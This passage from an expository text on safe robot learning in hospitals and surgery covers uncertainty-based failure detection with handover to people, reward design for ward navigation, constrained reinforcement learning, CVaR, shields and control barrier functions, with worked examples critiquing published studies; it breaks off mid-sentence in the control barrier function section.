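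### Estimating uncertainty

Uncertainty has two main sources. Measurement noise remains however much training data the developers collect, whereas model uncertainty comes from too little relevant data and shrinks as they add more. If an image is blurred, the robot can take another one, but if the patient's behaviour is unfamiliar, another image may not help and the robot should probably call a nurse.

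Researchers estimate model uncertainty in several ways. A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a range of possible values instead of a single value, but it is slow and difficult to train. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, with some of its units switched off at random each time, and measures how much the answers vary. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights.

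Suppose three networks estimate that a patient is 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres away. The variance, which is the average squared difference from their mean, is about 0.007 square metres. If a blanket covers the patient and the estimates change to 1, 2 and 3 metres, the variance rises to about 0.67 square metres, a hundred times as much. The mean is 2 metres in both cases, but the robot should rely on it much less in the second.

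The variance between an ensemble's networks does not reveal errors that they all share. If no training image showed a patient under a blanket, all three networks might estimate that the patient is 2 metres away when the true distance is 1.2 metres. The variance would be close to zero, so the robot would assign high confidence to the wrong distance. Using different sensors or training data for each network can make shared errors less likely. However, Namba and Yamada warn that combining networks with different input sizes can reduce performance, because resizing the data may not suit the original networks.

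*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) compared dropout with an ensemble of five networks on the da Vinci Research Kit. The robot, trained only on a simulated box of soft material, had to pull pieces of chicken muscle into a given shape. With dropout, it failed all ten trials under familiar conditions. With the ensemble, it succeeded in all 20 familiar trials, but in only one of 15 with a bad grasping point, an unfamiliar tissue shape or a task that needed several kinds of movement.

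Disagreement in the ensemble, measured by variance, was a poor guide to failure because it was similar in successful and failed trials. The change in variance at the first step was much more informative. The variance tended to fall further when the robot was going to succeed. The researchers used 30 trials to set a threshold for this fall. If the variance fell by less than the threshold, the robot asked a person to finish the task by remote control.

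They then ran 40 test trials, half on chicken and half on beef. The robot would have failed 21 of them on its own. A threshold on the variance in position caught 19 of these failures and missed two, or 9.5%. It also triggered a call for help in four of the other 19 trials, which the robot could have completed alone, a false-alarm rate of 21.1%. Adding a threshold on rotation cut the missed failures to one but raised the false alarms to nine.

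With the position threshold, the success rate rose from 47.5% to 95%. This is a good result for the robot's ability to ask for help, but it doesn't show that the robot became better at handling tissue, because a person finished 23 of the 40 trials. The threshold transferred well from chicken to beef without adjustment. It did worse on a two-arm task, where the robot asked for help in seven of ten trials but needed it in only one.

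### Uncertainty-aware suturing

Empleo and colleagues used an ensemble both to choose a suturing robot's movements and to decide when it should stop. The task was to insert a needle into a phantom, and all the tests were in a simulator. A program that had the exact positions of the needle and the entry point generated about 100 demonstrations for training and 33 for validation.

The researchers used these demonstrations to train four diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes the noise in stages until a sequence of movements remains. In this study, the endoscope image and the position of the robot's arm guided the process. The robot then went through the following steps:

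1. Each policy predicts the next eight movements.
2. The system averages the four predictions, and the robot would normally carry out the first four movements of the average.
3. The system measures how much the predictions differ and takes the largest value as its uncertainty.
4. A statistical test compares this value with those from familiar runs, at a significance level of 5%.
5. If the value does not fit the familiar runs, the system hands control to the surgeon before the robot moves.

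Uncertainty therefore works as a switch in this design, so the robot does not move more slowly or gently as the policies begin to disagree. A separate control barrier function is meant to keep the needle within a safe region if the uncertainty test misses a problem.

The researchers made the simulated robot drop the needle in 12 runs and moved the camera in eight. They moved the phantom during nine runs, and in another 27 they moved it after the needle had gone in. Uncertainty rose in all four experiments, although not every movement of the phantom raised it. In their example of a dropped needle, the system detected the drop only at step 30, although it happened at step 8. They suggest that the phantom and the robot's arm hid most of the needle, so the image changed very little when it fell.

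The study gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rate matters because a test at the 5% level, applied to every prediction, could interrupt a long operation many times. For each experiment, the researchers applied the test to the highest uncertainty across the repeated runs, so one very uncertain run was enough to trigger a detection. They let the policy continue after each detection to observe what it would do, so they did not test whether a surgeon could take over in time.

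The policy often tried to correct its movement after a disturbance. The journal version, *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning Framework for Robotic Suturing* (2026), also reports its ability to compensate for a moving suture pad. A strict handover would prevent some of these recoveries, so the designers have to decide how much useful autonomy to give up for caution.

Policies can also disagree when each has a good plan. If there are two good ways around an obstacle, some policies may choose the left and others the right, which makes the variance high. Averaging these plans could send the instrument straight into the obstacle, so a handover may still be the right response.

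### Learning what normal movement looks like

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns how a scene normally changes during a successful task and raises an alarm when the camera records something else. The detector does not rely on disagreement between policies. Training needs no examples of failure, which is useful in surgery because failures are rare and take many forms.

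The detector compresses each image into a set of numbers. It uses the last four sets and the next four commands to the robot to learn which images normally follow. When the real image arrives, the detector scores how unusual it is. Because it also has the commands, it can detect when the robot should have moved but the image stayed the same.

To set the threshold, the researchers recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and took the highest of these. If a twentieth run succeeds under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%. This method, called conformal calibration, limits false alarms but does not guarantee a limit on missed failures. The 5% limit may also not hold in another hospital, where even successful runs can look different.

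The tests covered two tasks in simulation and two on the da Vinci Research Kit with synthetic tissue. With a camera at the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful ones. The researchers compared it with several other detectors, including one that judges each moment separately and an ensemble of three policies adapted from Thompson and colleagues. The table shows how many failures each detector caught. The first two used the wrist camera.

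| Failure | Failed runs | Normal-movement detector | Single-moment detector | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped needle | 20 | 20 | 12 | 19 |
| Slipping needle | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar starting position | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Simulated blood on the image, needle task | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Frozen camera | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Misaligned tube during insertion | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| All 20 types of failure | 320 | 95.6% | 61.9% | 32.2% |

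The ensemble was good at detecting a dropped needle but missed every frozen camera. When a camera freezes, all three policies receive the same old image, which does not cause them to disagree. The ensemble's poor result for unfamiliar starting positions is more worrying, since detecting unfamiliar conditions is one of its main purposes. One possible reason is that this version looked for changes in disagreement, and the unfamiliar position was there from the start.

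The camera's position also greatly affected detection. With a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace, the new detector caught only 46.2% of failures. It missed 17 of the 20 unfamiliar starting positions, whereas the single-moment detector missed one. Huang and colleagues suggest that a detector which compares each image with recent ones may work less well when those are already abnormal. Together, the two detectors caught 64.1% of failures with the fixed camera, without any false alarms. Huang and colleagues also note that a simple dedicated check may be enough to detect a frozen camera.

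The wrist-camera detector took 0.98 seconds on average to raise an alarm after a failure began. It took 0.07 seconds for simulated blood but 3.44 seconds for an unfamiliar starting position. An instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second would travel about a centimetre during the average delay, which could be too far near a blood vessel. The detector did better on failures the researchers induced (98.7%) than on those the policy produced on its own (87.8%). The second figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, although one operator supplied all the demonstrations and no test used real tissue.

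Detection rates also depend on what counts as a detection. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as detected if a warning comes at any point in the run, even before anything has gone wrong, and measures the time to the first warning separately. Huang and colleagues count only warnings at or after the start of the failure. Neither rule requires the warning to come early enough to prevent harm, so a hospital would need to know the delay as well as the detection rate.

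All these results come from surgical tasks, and the performance of a detector tuned to a needle and a gripper is weak evidence of how well a robot could recognise an unfamiliar patient. For ward robots, Zhao and colleagues report that learned navigation adapts poorly to new layouts and unpredictable movement.

### Treating uncertain cases as dangerous

Designers have to decide how a robot should use its estimate of its own uncertainty. In 2018, Fujiwara and colleagues proposed asymmetric classification, which treats an uncertain case as dangerous. According to *Risks of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applied to Fall Prevention Assist*, this makes dangerous mistakes less likely but makes classification among several categories less accurate.

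An ordinary classifier chooses the most probable answer. If it gives a 97% probability that a patient is asleep and 3% that the patient is getting up, it chooses "asleep". This treats both mistakes as equally bad, but missing a patient who is getting up may lead to a broken hip, while a false alarm means a short walk for a nurse.

The costs determine where the threshold should be. Let p be the probability of danger, and suppose a missed danger costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If the robot does nothing, the expected cost is 100 × p. If it intervenes, the expected cost is 1 × (1 − p), because the intervention is wasted only when there is no danger. It should intervene when:

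100p > 1 − p

This gives p > 1/101, a threshold slightly below 1%. The patient's 3% probability of getting up is well above it, so the robot should respond even though the patient is probably asleep. The calculation assumes that the intervention prevents the harm and causes none of its own. If the robot is already supporting a patient's weight, suddenly stopping or letting go could be more dangerous than continuing.

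The ratio of 100 to 1 is only an example, but Thompson and colleagues suggest how to choose one. A needless call for help can cause harm by distracting the surgeon from another patient or robot. If one in 100 needless calls led to a failure elsewhere as serious as the one the robot was trying to prevent, the ratio would be 100 to 1. A busy hospital, where distractions are more dangerous, would need a higher threshold for calling.

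A low threshold leads to many false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 situations are dangerous, and the robot detects 95% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). It raises 95 true alarms, misses five dangers, and raises 990 false alarms, which is 10% of the 9,900 safe situations. Only about 9% of its 1,085 alarms are true. For half of the alarms to be true at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99%.

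With the same costs, the detector is still useful. Its five missed dangers cost 500 and its false alarms 990, a total of 1,490. A robot that never intervened would cost 10,000, and one that always intervened would cost 9,900. But the calculation assumes that nurses keep responding to alarms as they did at first. If alarm fatigue leads them to ignore some true alarms, much of the benefit disappears.

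The same arithmetic applies to the surgical detector. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, 80% of the runs were failures, so nearly all the alarms were true. If a better policy failed in only 1% of runs and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 28% of the alarms would be true. The surgeon would have to check more than two false alarms for every true one.

Asymmetric classification works only if the probabilities are roughly right. If the real probability that a patient is getting up is 5% but the network estimates 0.1%, the robot will do nothing, even with a threshold of 1/101. Lowering the threshold further would produce many more alarms and might still miss the most confident errors. A pressure sensor under the mattress could catch some of these errors, because it would register the patient's weight leaving the bed regardless of the camera network's output.

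## Training with rewards, constraints and simulation

A robot that recognises a patient correctly can still move dangerously, because its reward is only a numerical approximation of its designers' aims. Designers can correct a faulty reward or set a separate limit on harm.

### How a reward produces unsafe behavior

The simplest mistake is to leave something out of the reward, such as the damage from pushing a drip stand aside. Forbidding every side effect would not work either. The textbook page *13.10 Social Impact* notes that a robot delivering outdoors may be unable to avoid running over ants. In a hospital, the designers have to assign a numerical value to each side effect, from harmless ones such as brushing against a curtain to harmful ones such as pulling on a drip line.

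Namba and Yamada describe a different mistake. They argue that a small reward becomes infinite if the robot collects it for ever, so the robot may choose a low-risk action over its task, however large the reward for the task is. This is true only without discounting, and their own discount factor of 0.9 keeps the total finite. Suppose a robot receives 0.04 for every step in which it stands at a safe distance from everyone. If it never moves, it collects:

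0.04 + 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.9² + … = 0.04 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.4

With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the robot earns nothing on the way, idling still scores higher. A robot that should be helping a patient to stand would stay in the corner and have no collisions on its safety record.

A higher discount factor makes a robot act earlier on a distant fall risk, but it also strengthens the incentive to idle instead of reaching the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal is worth 0.90 and idling is worth 4.

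Namba and Yamada recommend combining positive and negative rewards. If every step carries a penalty of 0.04, the total discounted penalty is 0.4 for standing still for ever and about 0.26 for the ten-step journey, which also earns a reward of 0.35. Going to the goal is now better than standing still from any distance, but the advantage shrinks as the distance grows. From 50 steps away it is less than 0.01, and the errors in a network's Q-values can easily be larger.

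Designers therefore often give some of the reward before the robot finishes the task. Namba and Yamada point out that this partly brings back hand-written rules, which may lead the robot to a poor solution. It can also create a loophole. If a robot receives 0.1 for every metre it moves towards a bed and no penalty for moving away, it can collect unlimited reward by driving back and forth.

*Transformer-based human-motion forecasting coupled with safe reinforcement learning for telepresence robot co-navigation* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward without this loophole to train a simulated telepresence robot, a screen and camera on wheels through which a distant doctor or relative can visit a patient. The reward is proportional to how much closer the robot gets to its goal, so the robot loses what it gained if it moves back. The penalty for crowding people grows with the square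 of the robot's intrusion into their comfort radius. With a radius of 50 centimetres, the penalty for passing at 10 centimetres is 16 times the penalty for passing at 40.

### Steering around emergency patients

In 2021 Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues, in *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*, presented SafeDQN, a deep Q-network for a robot that delivers supplies without disturbing the treatment of the sickest patients. Clinicians use the word "acuity" for how severe and urgent a patient's condition is. After several years of design work with emergency staff, the researchers chose two visible signs of high acuity: more staff around the patient, and faster movement. They combined them in a score:

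acuity = v × P / (1 + T)

Here, v is the average speed of movement in a video of the bedside, P is the largest number of people in it, and T is the number of patients under treatment in the department. If six people are moving at a relative speed of 0.8 and the department has ten patients, the score is 0.8 × 6 / 11, or about 0.44. If two people are moving at 0.3, the score is about 0.05.

The score falls as the department fills up. With 20 patients, the same six people produce a score of only 0.23, so a fixed threshold could miss a critically ill patient when the department is busy. The formula also gives a low score to a stroke patient who is lying still beside one nurse.

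Taylor and colleagues found no videos of real emergency care that they could use, so they made 689 clips from YouTube, using search terms that included the titles of television series about emergency rooms. They labeled 550 clips as low-acuity and 139 as high-acuity, based on a program's count of the people in each clip. Their experiment can therefore show whether a robot avoids crowded bedsides, but not whether the patients there were the sickest.

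The robot moved around four simulated maps, one cell at a time, past five high-acuity and five low-acuity clips in random positions. Taylor and colleagues set these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 |
| Ordinary step | −0.04 |
| Passing a low-acuity patient | −0.15 |
| Returning to an earlier cell | −0.25 |
| Passing a high-acuity patient | −0.30 |
| Entering the area of a patient room | −0.75 |

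Under these rewards, the penalty for passing a high-acuity patient is 0.26 larger than for an ordinary step, and each extra step adds a penalty of 0.04. If we ignore discounting, the robot should therefore take a detour of up to six extra steps to avoid a high-acuity patient, and up to two to avoid a low-acuity patient. On routes of equal length, it should also disturb one high-acuity patient (a penalty of 0.38, including two ordinary steps) rather than three low-acuity ones (0.45), which few emergency doctors would agree to if asked.

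The paper also defines a reward for leaving the map, printed as 0.05 times the number of rows times the number of columns. The text describes it as a deterrent, so a minus sign is presumably missing. Under the printed formula, a robot on a map of 10 by 10 cells would earn 5 points for driving off the edge, compared with 1 for reaching its goal.

Taylor and colleagues compared SafeDQN with random movement and with A* and Dijkstra's algorithm, two standard ways to find the shortest path on a map. They ran every method 100 times on each map. They measured movement in the videos either by optical flow, which follows changes across the whole image, or by tracking distinctive points. Each table cell gives the average path length in steps, followed by the average number of high-acuity penalties.

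| Map | Movement measure | A* | Dijkstra | SafeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Optical flow | 12.6 / 0.1 | 11.6 / 0.1 | 11.3 / 0 |
| 1 | Points | 11.7 / 0.2 | 10.4 / 0.3 | 9.4 / 0.1 |
| 2 | Optical flow | 11.2 / 0 | 12.0 / 0.1 | 17.2 / 0.1 |
| 2 | Points | 11.9 / 0 | 12.0 / 0 | 10.6 / 0 |
| 3 | Optical flow | 10.9 / 0 | 10.2 / 0 | 10.1 / 0 |
| 3 | Points | 11.7 / 0.1 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 10.6 / 0 |
| 4 | Optical flow | 11.6 / 0.1 | 11.6 / 0.1 | 10.5 / 0 |
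| 4 | Points | 10.7 / 1.0 | 12.3 / 1.5 | 11.5 / 0.3 |

SafeDQN had significantly fewer high-acuity penalties than either algorithm, but about 70% of its total advantage over A* came from the last row alone. On Map 2 with optical flow, its path was six steps longer than that of A* and no safer. The paper reports the effect against A* as r = 0.084, which would be tiny for a correlation, but the figure matches the formula for the share of variation that the choice of method explains. A share of 8% is a stronger effect than a correlation of 0.084, though still modest.

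The path lengths are puzzling, because A* should find the shortest route, yet SafeDQN's average path was shorter in six of the eight rows. The paper doesn't explain this. If the methods had different starting points or goals, that may also explain some of the difference in penalties.

Taylor and colleagues also gave A* and Dijkstra's algorithm no information about the patients. A planner can treat a penalty as extra distance, so they could have given A* the same penalties and had it calculate the detours without training. Comparing the results would show what the learning adds.

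### Choosing the least risky path

SafeDQN's patients stay where they are. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Risk-Aware Safe Path Planning Based on Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, studied people who walk about, in simulated warehouses. Their planner uses ordinary Q-learning with a table, and keeps the reward apart from the estimate of risk:

1. The robot explores the map and learns its Q-values.
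2. The planner uses them to produce many good paths, and then removes those that closely resemble each other. In one example it cut 136 paths to 22.
3. It simulates each person's walk 2,000 times. If a person is in a certain cell at step 12 in 300 of these simulations, the risk for that cell at that step is 0.15.
4. It adds up the risks along each path, including the risk that the robot and a person try to swap cells, and chooses the path with the lowest total.

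With ten people on a map of 40 by 40 cells, the robot had 0.42 conflicts per run, compared with 1.39 for A*, even though Long and colleagues had also penalized conflicts in A*. It reached its goal in time and without a collision in 70% of runs, compared with 36% for A*. On a small map with one person, the planner significantly outperformed A* but not a deep Q-network or plain Q-learning. It took about 11 seconds there, while A* took less than a hundredth of a second.

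A 30% failure rate would be unacceptable on a ward, but this robot plans once and then doesn't react to anyone, whereas a real one would also brake. On the other hand, the planner is given each person's destination, information no hospital robot has.

Under the reward used in this study, a robot can hit people and still earn a positive total. It receives 10 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step and 2 for each collision, so a robot that hit four people on an 18-step journey to the goal would finish with 0.2.

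### Limits instead of penalties

Raising the penalty for a collision is the obvious remedy, and surgical researchers have used penalties too, for instance to train a policy that pulls tissue aside. But the designer then chooses the price of harm and finds out afterwards how much harm the robot causes. Constrained reinforcement learning reverses this. The designer chooses the acceptable amount of harm, and the training finds the price. The problem becomes:

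maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here, π is the policy, J_R is its expected total reward, J_C is its expected total harm and d is the limit on that harm. Harm can be anything the simulator can count, such as near-misses per journey. A hospital's safety committee could discuss whether d should be one near-miss in ten journeys or one in a hundred much more easily than whether the penalty for a near-miss should be 0.3 or 0.4.

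The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which combines reward and harm in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the current price of harm. Training alternates between improving the policy at this price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the limit is 0.10 near-misses per journey, λ is 2 and η is 5. If the robot averages 0.30 near-misses in the next batch of journeys, λ rises to 2 + 5 × 0.20 = 3. If the average then falls to 0.06, λ drops to 3 − 5 × 0.04 = 2.8.

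The multiplier that sets the penalty for exceeding a safety limit always reacts late. It keeps rising for as long as the robot is over the limit, even if the policy is already improving, and may end up too high. The robot then becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls and the violations return. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, found such oscillations, and frequent violations, in existing Lagrangian methods. They adjusted the multiplier with a control-engineering technique for rejecting disturbances, which cut violations by up to 74% in non-clinical experiments.

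For serious injuries, a hospital would want a limit of zero. But J_C can't be negative, so when the limit d is zero, the multiplier λ can never fall. Every accident in training raises it, until the reward hardly matters and standing still may be the best policy. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) gives this growth as a reason why standard Lagrangian methods can become unstable when the limit is near zero. Mohamed and colleagues cap the multiplier, which stops it from growing indefinitely, but once λ reaches the cap it acts like any other fixed penalty.

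### Rare but severe harm

J_C is an average, so robots that cause very different kinds of harm can have the same J_C. Suppose robot A bumps someone lightly on one journey in ten, with a severity of 1. Robot B never bumps anyone lightly, but on one journey in a thousand it knocks a patient over, with a severity of 100. Both cause an average harm of 0.1 per journey, so both satisfy a limit of 0.1.

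Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks at the worst journeys only. The designer chooses a level α, and CVaR is the average harm in the worst 1 − α of cases. At α = 0.99, the worst 1% of robot A's journeys all have a severity of 1, so its CVaR is 1. For robot B, a tenth of the worst 1% have a severity of 100 and the rest have none, so its CVaR is 10. The usual formula is:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over η of [ η + E[max(0, Z − η)] / (1 − α) ]

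Z is the harm on one journey, and E is the average over all journeys. η is a cut-off whose best value marks where the worst cases begin. For robot B, the best cut-off is 0, which gives 0.1 / 0.01 = 10.

The choice of α matters because at α = 0.9 both robots have a CVaR of exactly 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them. Estimating CVaR at a higher α takes more data, because 10,000 simulated journeys would contain only about ten of robot B's accidents. CVaR also reflects only accidents that the simulator can produce, so it omits the risk of a patient fainting if no simulated patient ever faints.

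### A constrained robot on a simulated ward

Mohamed and colleagues combined these methods in a system with a network that forecasts where people will walk over the next 0.8 to 1.6 seconds and a policy trained with the Lagrangian method and CVaR. A separate controller, called a safety filter, changes the policy's command when that command would break a safety limit. They tested the system in a simulated corridor and a simulated four-bed ward, over 2,400 runs in total, and then removed one part at a time.

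| Version | Success | Collisions per run | Average smallest distance to a person or bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window approach (hand-written) | 88.3% | 0.08 | 0.47 m |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 90.4% | 0.05 | 0.51 m |
| Full system | 98.0% | 0.02 | 0.66 m |
| Full system without forecasts | 92.1% | 0.05 | 0.54 m |
| Full system without CVaR | 96.4% | 0.03 | 0.61 m |
| Full system without the safety filter | 90.2% | 0.11 | 0.49 m |

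The full system was also slightly faster than ordinary reinforcement learning, averaging 10.5 seconds per journey against 10.8. In dense crowds it succeeded in 95.6% of runs, compared with 83.2%. These figures come from the paper's results tables, which do not support the abstract's claim of a 21.6% improvement in success and 47.3% fewer collisions than the best alternative.

CVaR seems to have helped a little. Without it, collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.03 per run, but each of these averages has a standard deviation of 0.01. Mohamed and colleagues also applied CVaR to a total cost that includes slow progress and jerky driving, so some of the "worst" journeys may simply have been long.

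The last row of the table is the most important for constrained training. Without the safety filter, the robot had more than twice as many collisions as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, although its training still counted broken constraints. The study therefore gives no evidence that the constraints made the policy itself safer. Perhaps a policy trained with a filter learns less caution because the filter corrects its mistakes. Mohamed and colleagues were aware of this danger, so they gave the critic network information about the filter's corrections and discouraged the policy from needing large ones.

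A constraint also limits only what it measures. In these tests, a collision means that the centres of the robot and a person are less than 20 centimetres apart, and a near-miss means they are 20 to 30 centimetres apart. The robot's own radius is about 18 centimetres, which leaves only about 2 centimetres for the person's radius. Near-misses took up 2.6% of the full system's time steps, and many of them would probably have been collisions with a real body. The paper's mathematical section adds both radii to the safe distance, so the fault is in the scoring, not the method.

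### Mistakes in simulation

The robots in these studies learned by making mistakes. Mohamed and colleagues show training over 10,000 runs, and Taylor and colleagues allowed up to 10,000, with one action in ten chosen at random. Collisions make this training impossible on a real ward, because the robot learns to obey a constraint only after breaking it often enough. Time is a smaller obstacle, since 10,000 runs of about ten seconds each would take little more than a day.

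Some algorithms make learning less erratic. Proximal policy optimisation, which Mohamed and colleagues used, removes the incentive for large changes in a single update. If the old policy turned left with a probability of 0.50 and the designer allows a change of 20%, raising the probability above 0.60 brings no further benefit in that update. Zhao and colleagues credit a related method with preventing sudden collapses in behavior when a robot explores narrow, crowded passages. But limiting how fast the policy changes does not stop a robot from gradually learning something dangerous.

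A robot trained in simulation may learn to depend on how the simulated people behave. In Taylor and colleagues' simulation, the patients never move. The people in the warehouse study walk to their destinations without reacting to the robot, while those on the simulated ward follow a standard rule for avoiding collisions. A robot trained among people who always step aside may rely on this even when it meets a patient with a walking frame who can't. If the simulated people never step aside, the robot may become too cautious to get through a busy corridor. A ward has both kinds of people, so it would be sensible to train the robot with a mixture and test it with some who were left out of training.

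Physical differences, such as delay, are easier to vary. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, Mohamed and colleagues' robot had a success rate of 94.0%, compared with 82.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their policy receives the delay as an input, so it can compensate as long as the robot measures the delay correctly.

It is harder to simulate how a patient feels. In *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues asked 33 healthcare practitioners to stand in for patients. They used these sessions to build a model that generates exercise performance and ratings of exertion, then used the model to train the robot's policy. This is much safer than training on patients, and practitioners know how patients behave. But healthy practitioners who imitate exhaustion are still guessing, so the policy may learn to respond to their guesses rather than to real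 exhaustion.

Recordings are another source of training data. Long and colleagues cite earlier work that used recorded interactions between people for training, on the grounds that experiments with people may be unsafe and accurate simulators are often infeasible. Such training needs no exploration, but recordings can't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently, so the robot learns little about movements that staff never make.

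Designers can also limit learning to part of the system. *Risk-Aware Decision Making for Service Robots*, from the University of Utah, describes a robot that brings a patient a walking aid to prevent a fall. The robot uses learning for prediction and a model-based controller for movement. The researchers argue that end-to-end learning works only in specific scenarios, while purely model-based methods tend to have large modelling errors. Differences between the simulator and the ward can still make the robot's predictions wrong, but engineers can inspect how the controller responds to those predictions.

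### Learning the reward from experts

Choosing rewards by hand is difficult, as the trade-off between one critical patient and three others shows. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain observed behavior. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.04, and a nurse walks four extra steps to avoid squeezing past a patient who is getting up. The penalty for passing the patient must then be at least 0.16 more than for an ordinary step. If she does not walk eight extra steps in the same situation, it is at most 0.32 more. Further examples would narrow this range. SafeDQN's figure of 0.26 lies between these bounds, but its designers chose it by hand.

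Namba's fall-prevention method, which is based on this idea, then trains the robot by ordinary deep reinforcement learning with the inferred reward and actions, and updates both during training. The abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how closely the robot's choices matched the staff's, or whether they would have prevented more falls than choices learned from a hand-written reward.

Inferring a reward from behavior is difficult partly because many rewards can explain the same behavior. A reward that is always zero explains any behavior, because it makes every action equally good. A nurse may take a longer route for several reasons, such as to speak to a colleague. Inverse reinforcement learning methods add assumptions to choose among the possible rewards, so the reward they infer depends on those assumptions.

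Experts also provide the least information about severe harms, which matter most for safety. Good nurses rarely let a patient fall, so their records contain few falls, and the method has little data for estimating how bad a fall is. Designers would do better to set the limits on severe harm themselves and use staff behavior for everyday choices, such as how much room to leave beside a bed.

In *Preference Learning*, Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) consider a robot that helps someone with rehabilitation exercises. A reward for completing the stretches each day does not account for what is particular to that person, so they propose that the robot infer preferences by watching the user over time. This could make a robot much more pleasant to live with. But a patient who always walks to the toilet alone shows a strong preference for independence, and a robot that learned only from this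 would keep out of the way even on a night when the patient needed help walking. A fixed limit on fall risk would still apply, whatever the robot had learned about the patient's habits.

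## Safety filters that correct unsafe movements

A policy that stays within a limit on nearly every simulated journey can still break it on the ward. A safety filter therefore checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the motors. If the action would break a stated limit, such as a minimum distance from a patient, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted action. Otherwise, it passes the action on unchanged. The policy can be any kind of network, because the filter uses only the policy's output.

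A filter that corrects unsafe movements did more than any other part of the system to prevent collisions in Mohamed and colleagues' simulated ward. But engineers must give the filter a precise limit and a model of how the robot and its surroundings can move. If either is wrong, the filter may allow a dangerous action.

### Shields for a short list of actions

If a robot chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as the Nagoya robot's 37, a computer can work out in advance which ones are permitted. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) called this kind of filter a shield. The shield's designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, and add a simplified model of the robot's surroundings.

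The computer then treats safety as a game. In each round, the surroundings change in any way the model allows, and then the robot acts. The computer finds every state from which the robot can follow the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the robot within these states, so the robot always has at least one permitted action.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their safety filter, called a shield, with a 100-litre tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close. The same kind of planning could keep a ward robot out of a gap between two beds if a patient might block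 the way out.

Designers can place a shield before the policy, to list the permitted actions, or after it, to replace a forbidden choice. The second arrangement also works with a policy that is already trained. It suits a deep Q-network particularly well, because the Q-values rank all the actions. If driving ahead has a Q-value of 4.0, turning left 3.8 and stopping 3.5, and the shield forbids the first two, the robot stops.

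The researchers tested shields in five non-clinical settings: two grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. The car, which used a deep Q-network, never crashed with a shield but was still crashing at the end of training without one. Shielded programs did at least as well at their tasks as unshielded ones, and most learned faster.

A shield does not guarantee safety when the surroundings do something that its model rules out. If the model assumes that patients walk at no more than 1 metre per second, the guarantee does not cover a patient who stumbles forward at 2 metres per second. A more detailed model makes the game much larger. The water tank needed only 602 states, but five people on a map of 40 by 40 cells can occupy about 10 million billion combinations of positions. Designers would have to simplify the model, perhaps by including only the nearest person,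 and then check that the simplification is safe.

### Control barrier functions

A surgical instrument can move at any speed in any direction, so a list of actions is impractical. Engineers instead use a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter permits a command only if it satisfies:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The gain, γ, sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. The robot may approach the boundary quickly when it is far away and h is large, but at the boundary h is zero and may not fall any further.

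The simplest case is a tool that moves along a line towards a no-go zone. If h is the distance to the zone, the rule becomes:

approach speed ≤ γ × distance

With a gain of 5 per second, a tool 4 millimetres from the zone may approach it at up to 20 millimetres per second, but a tool 1 millimetre away may approach at only up to 5 millimetres per second. A tool that always approaches at the maximum permitted speed halves its distance about every 0.14 seconds and never enters the zone.

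Real tools do not move at exactly the commanded speed. If the speed may be wrong by 2 millimetres per second, the filter has to subtract 2 from each limit:

| Distance to the zone | Permitted approach, exact speed | Permitted approach, speed uncertain by 2 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 20 mm/s | 18 mm/s |
| 1 mm | 5 mm/s | 3 mm/s |
| 0.4 mm | 2 mm/s | 0 |
| 0.2 mm | 1 mm/s | Must retreat at 1 mm/s |

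The uncertainty therefore adds a strip 0.4 millimetres wide that the tool may not enter. A less accurate robot would need a wider strip, which could make part of the operation impossible.

In two or three dimensions, many commands may satisfy the limit, and the filter has to choose the one closest to the policy's proposal. When the command is a velocity, a, it solves this problem at each step:

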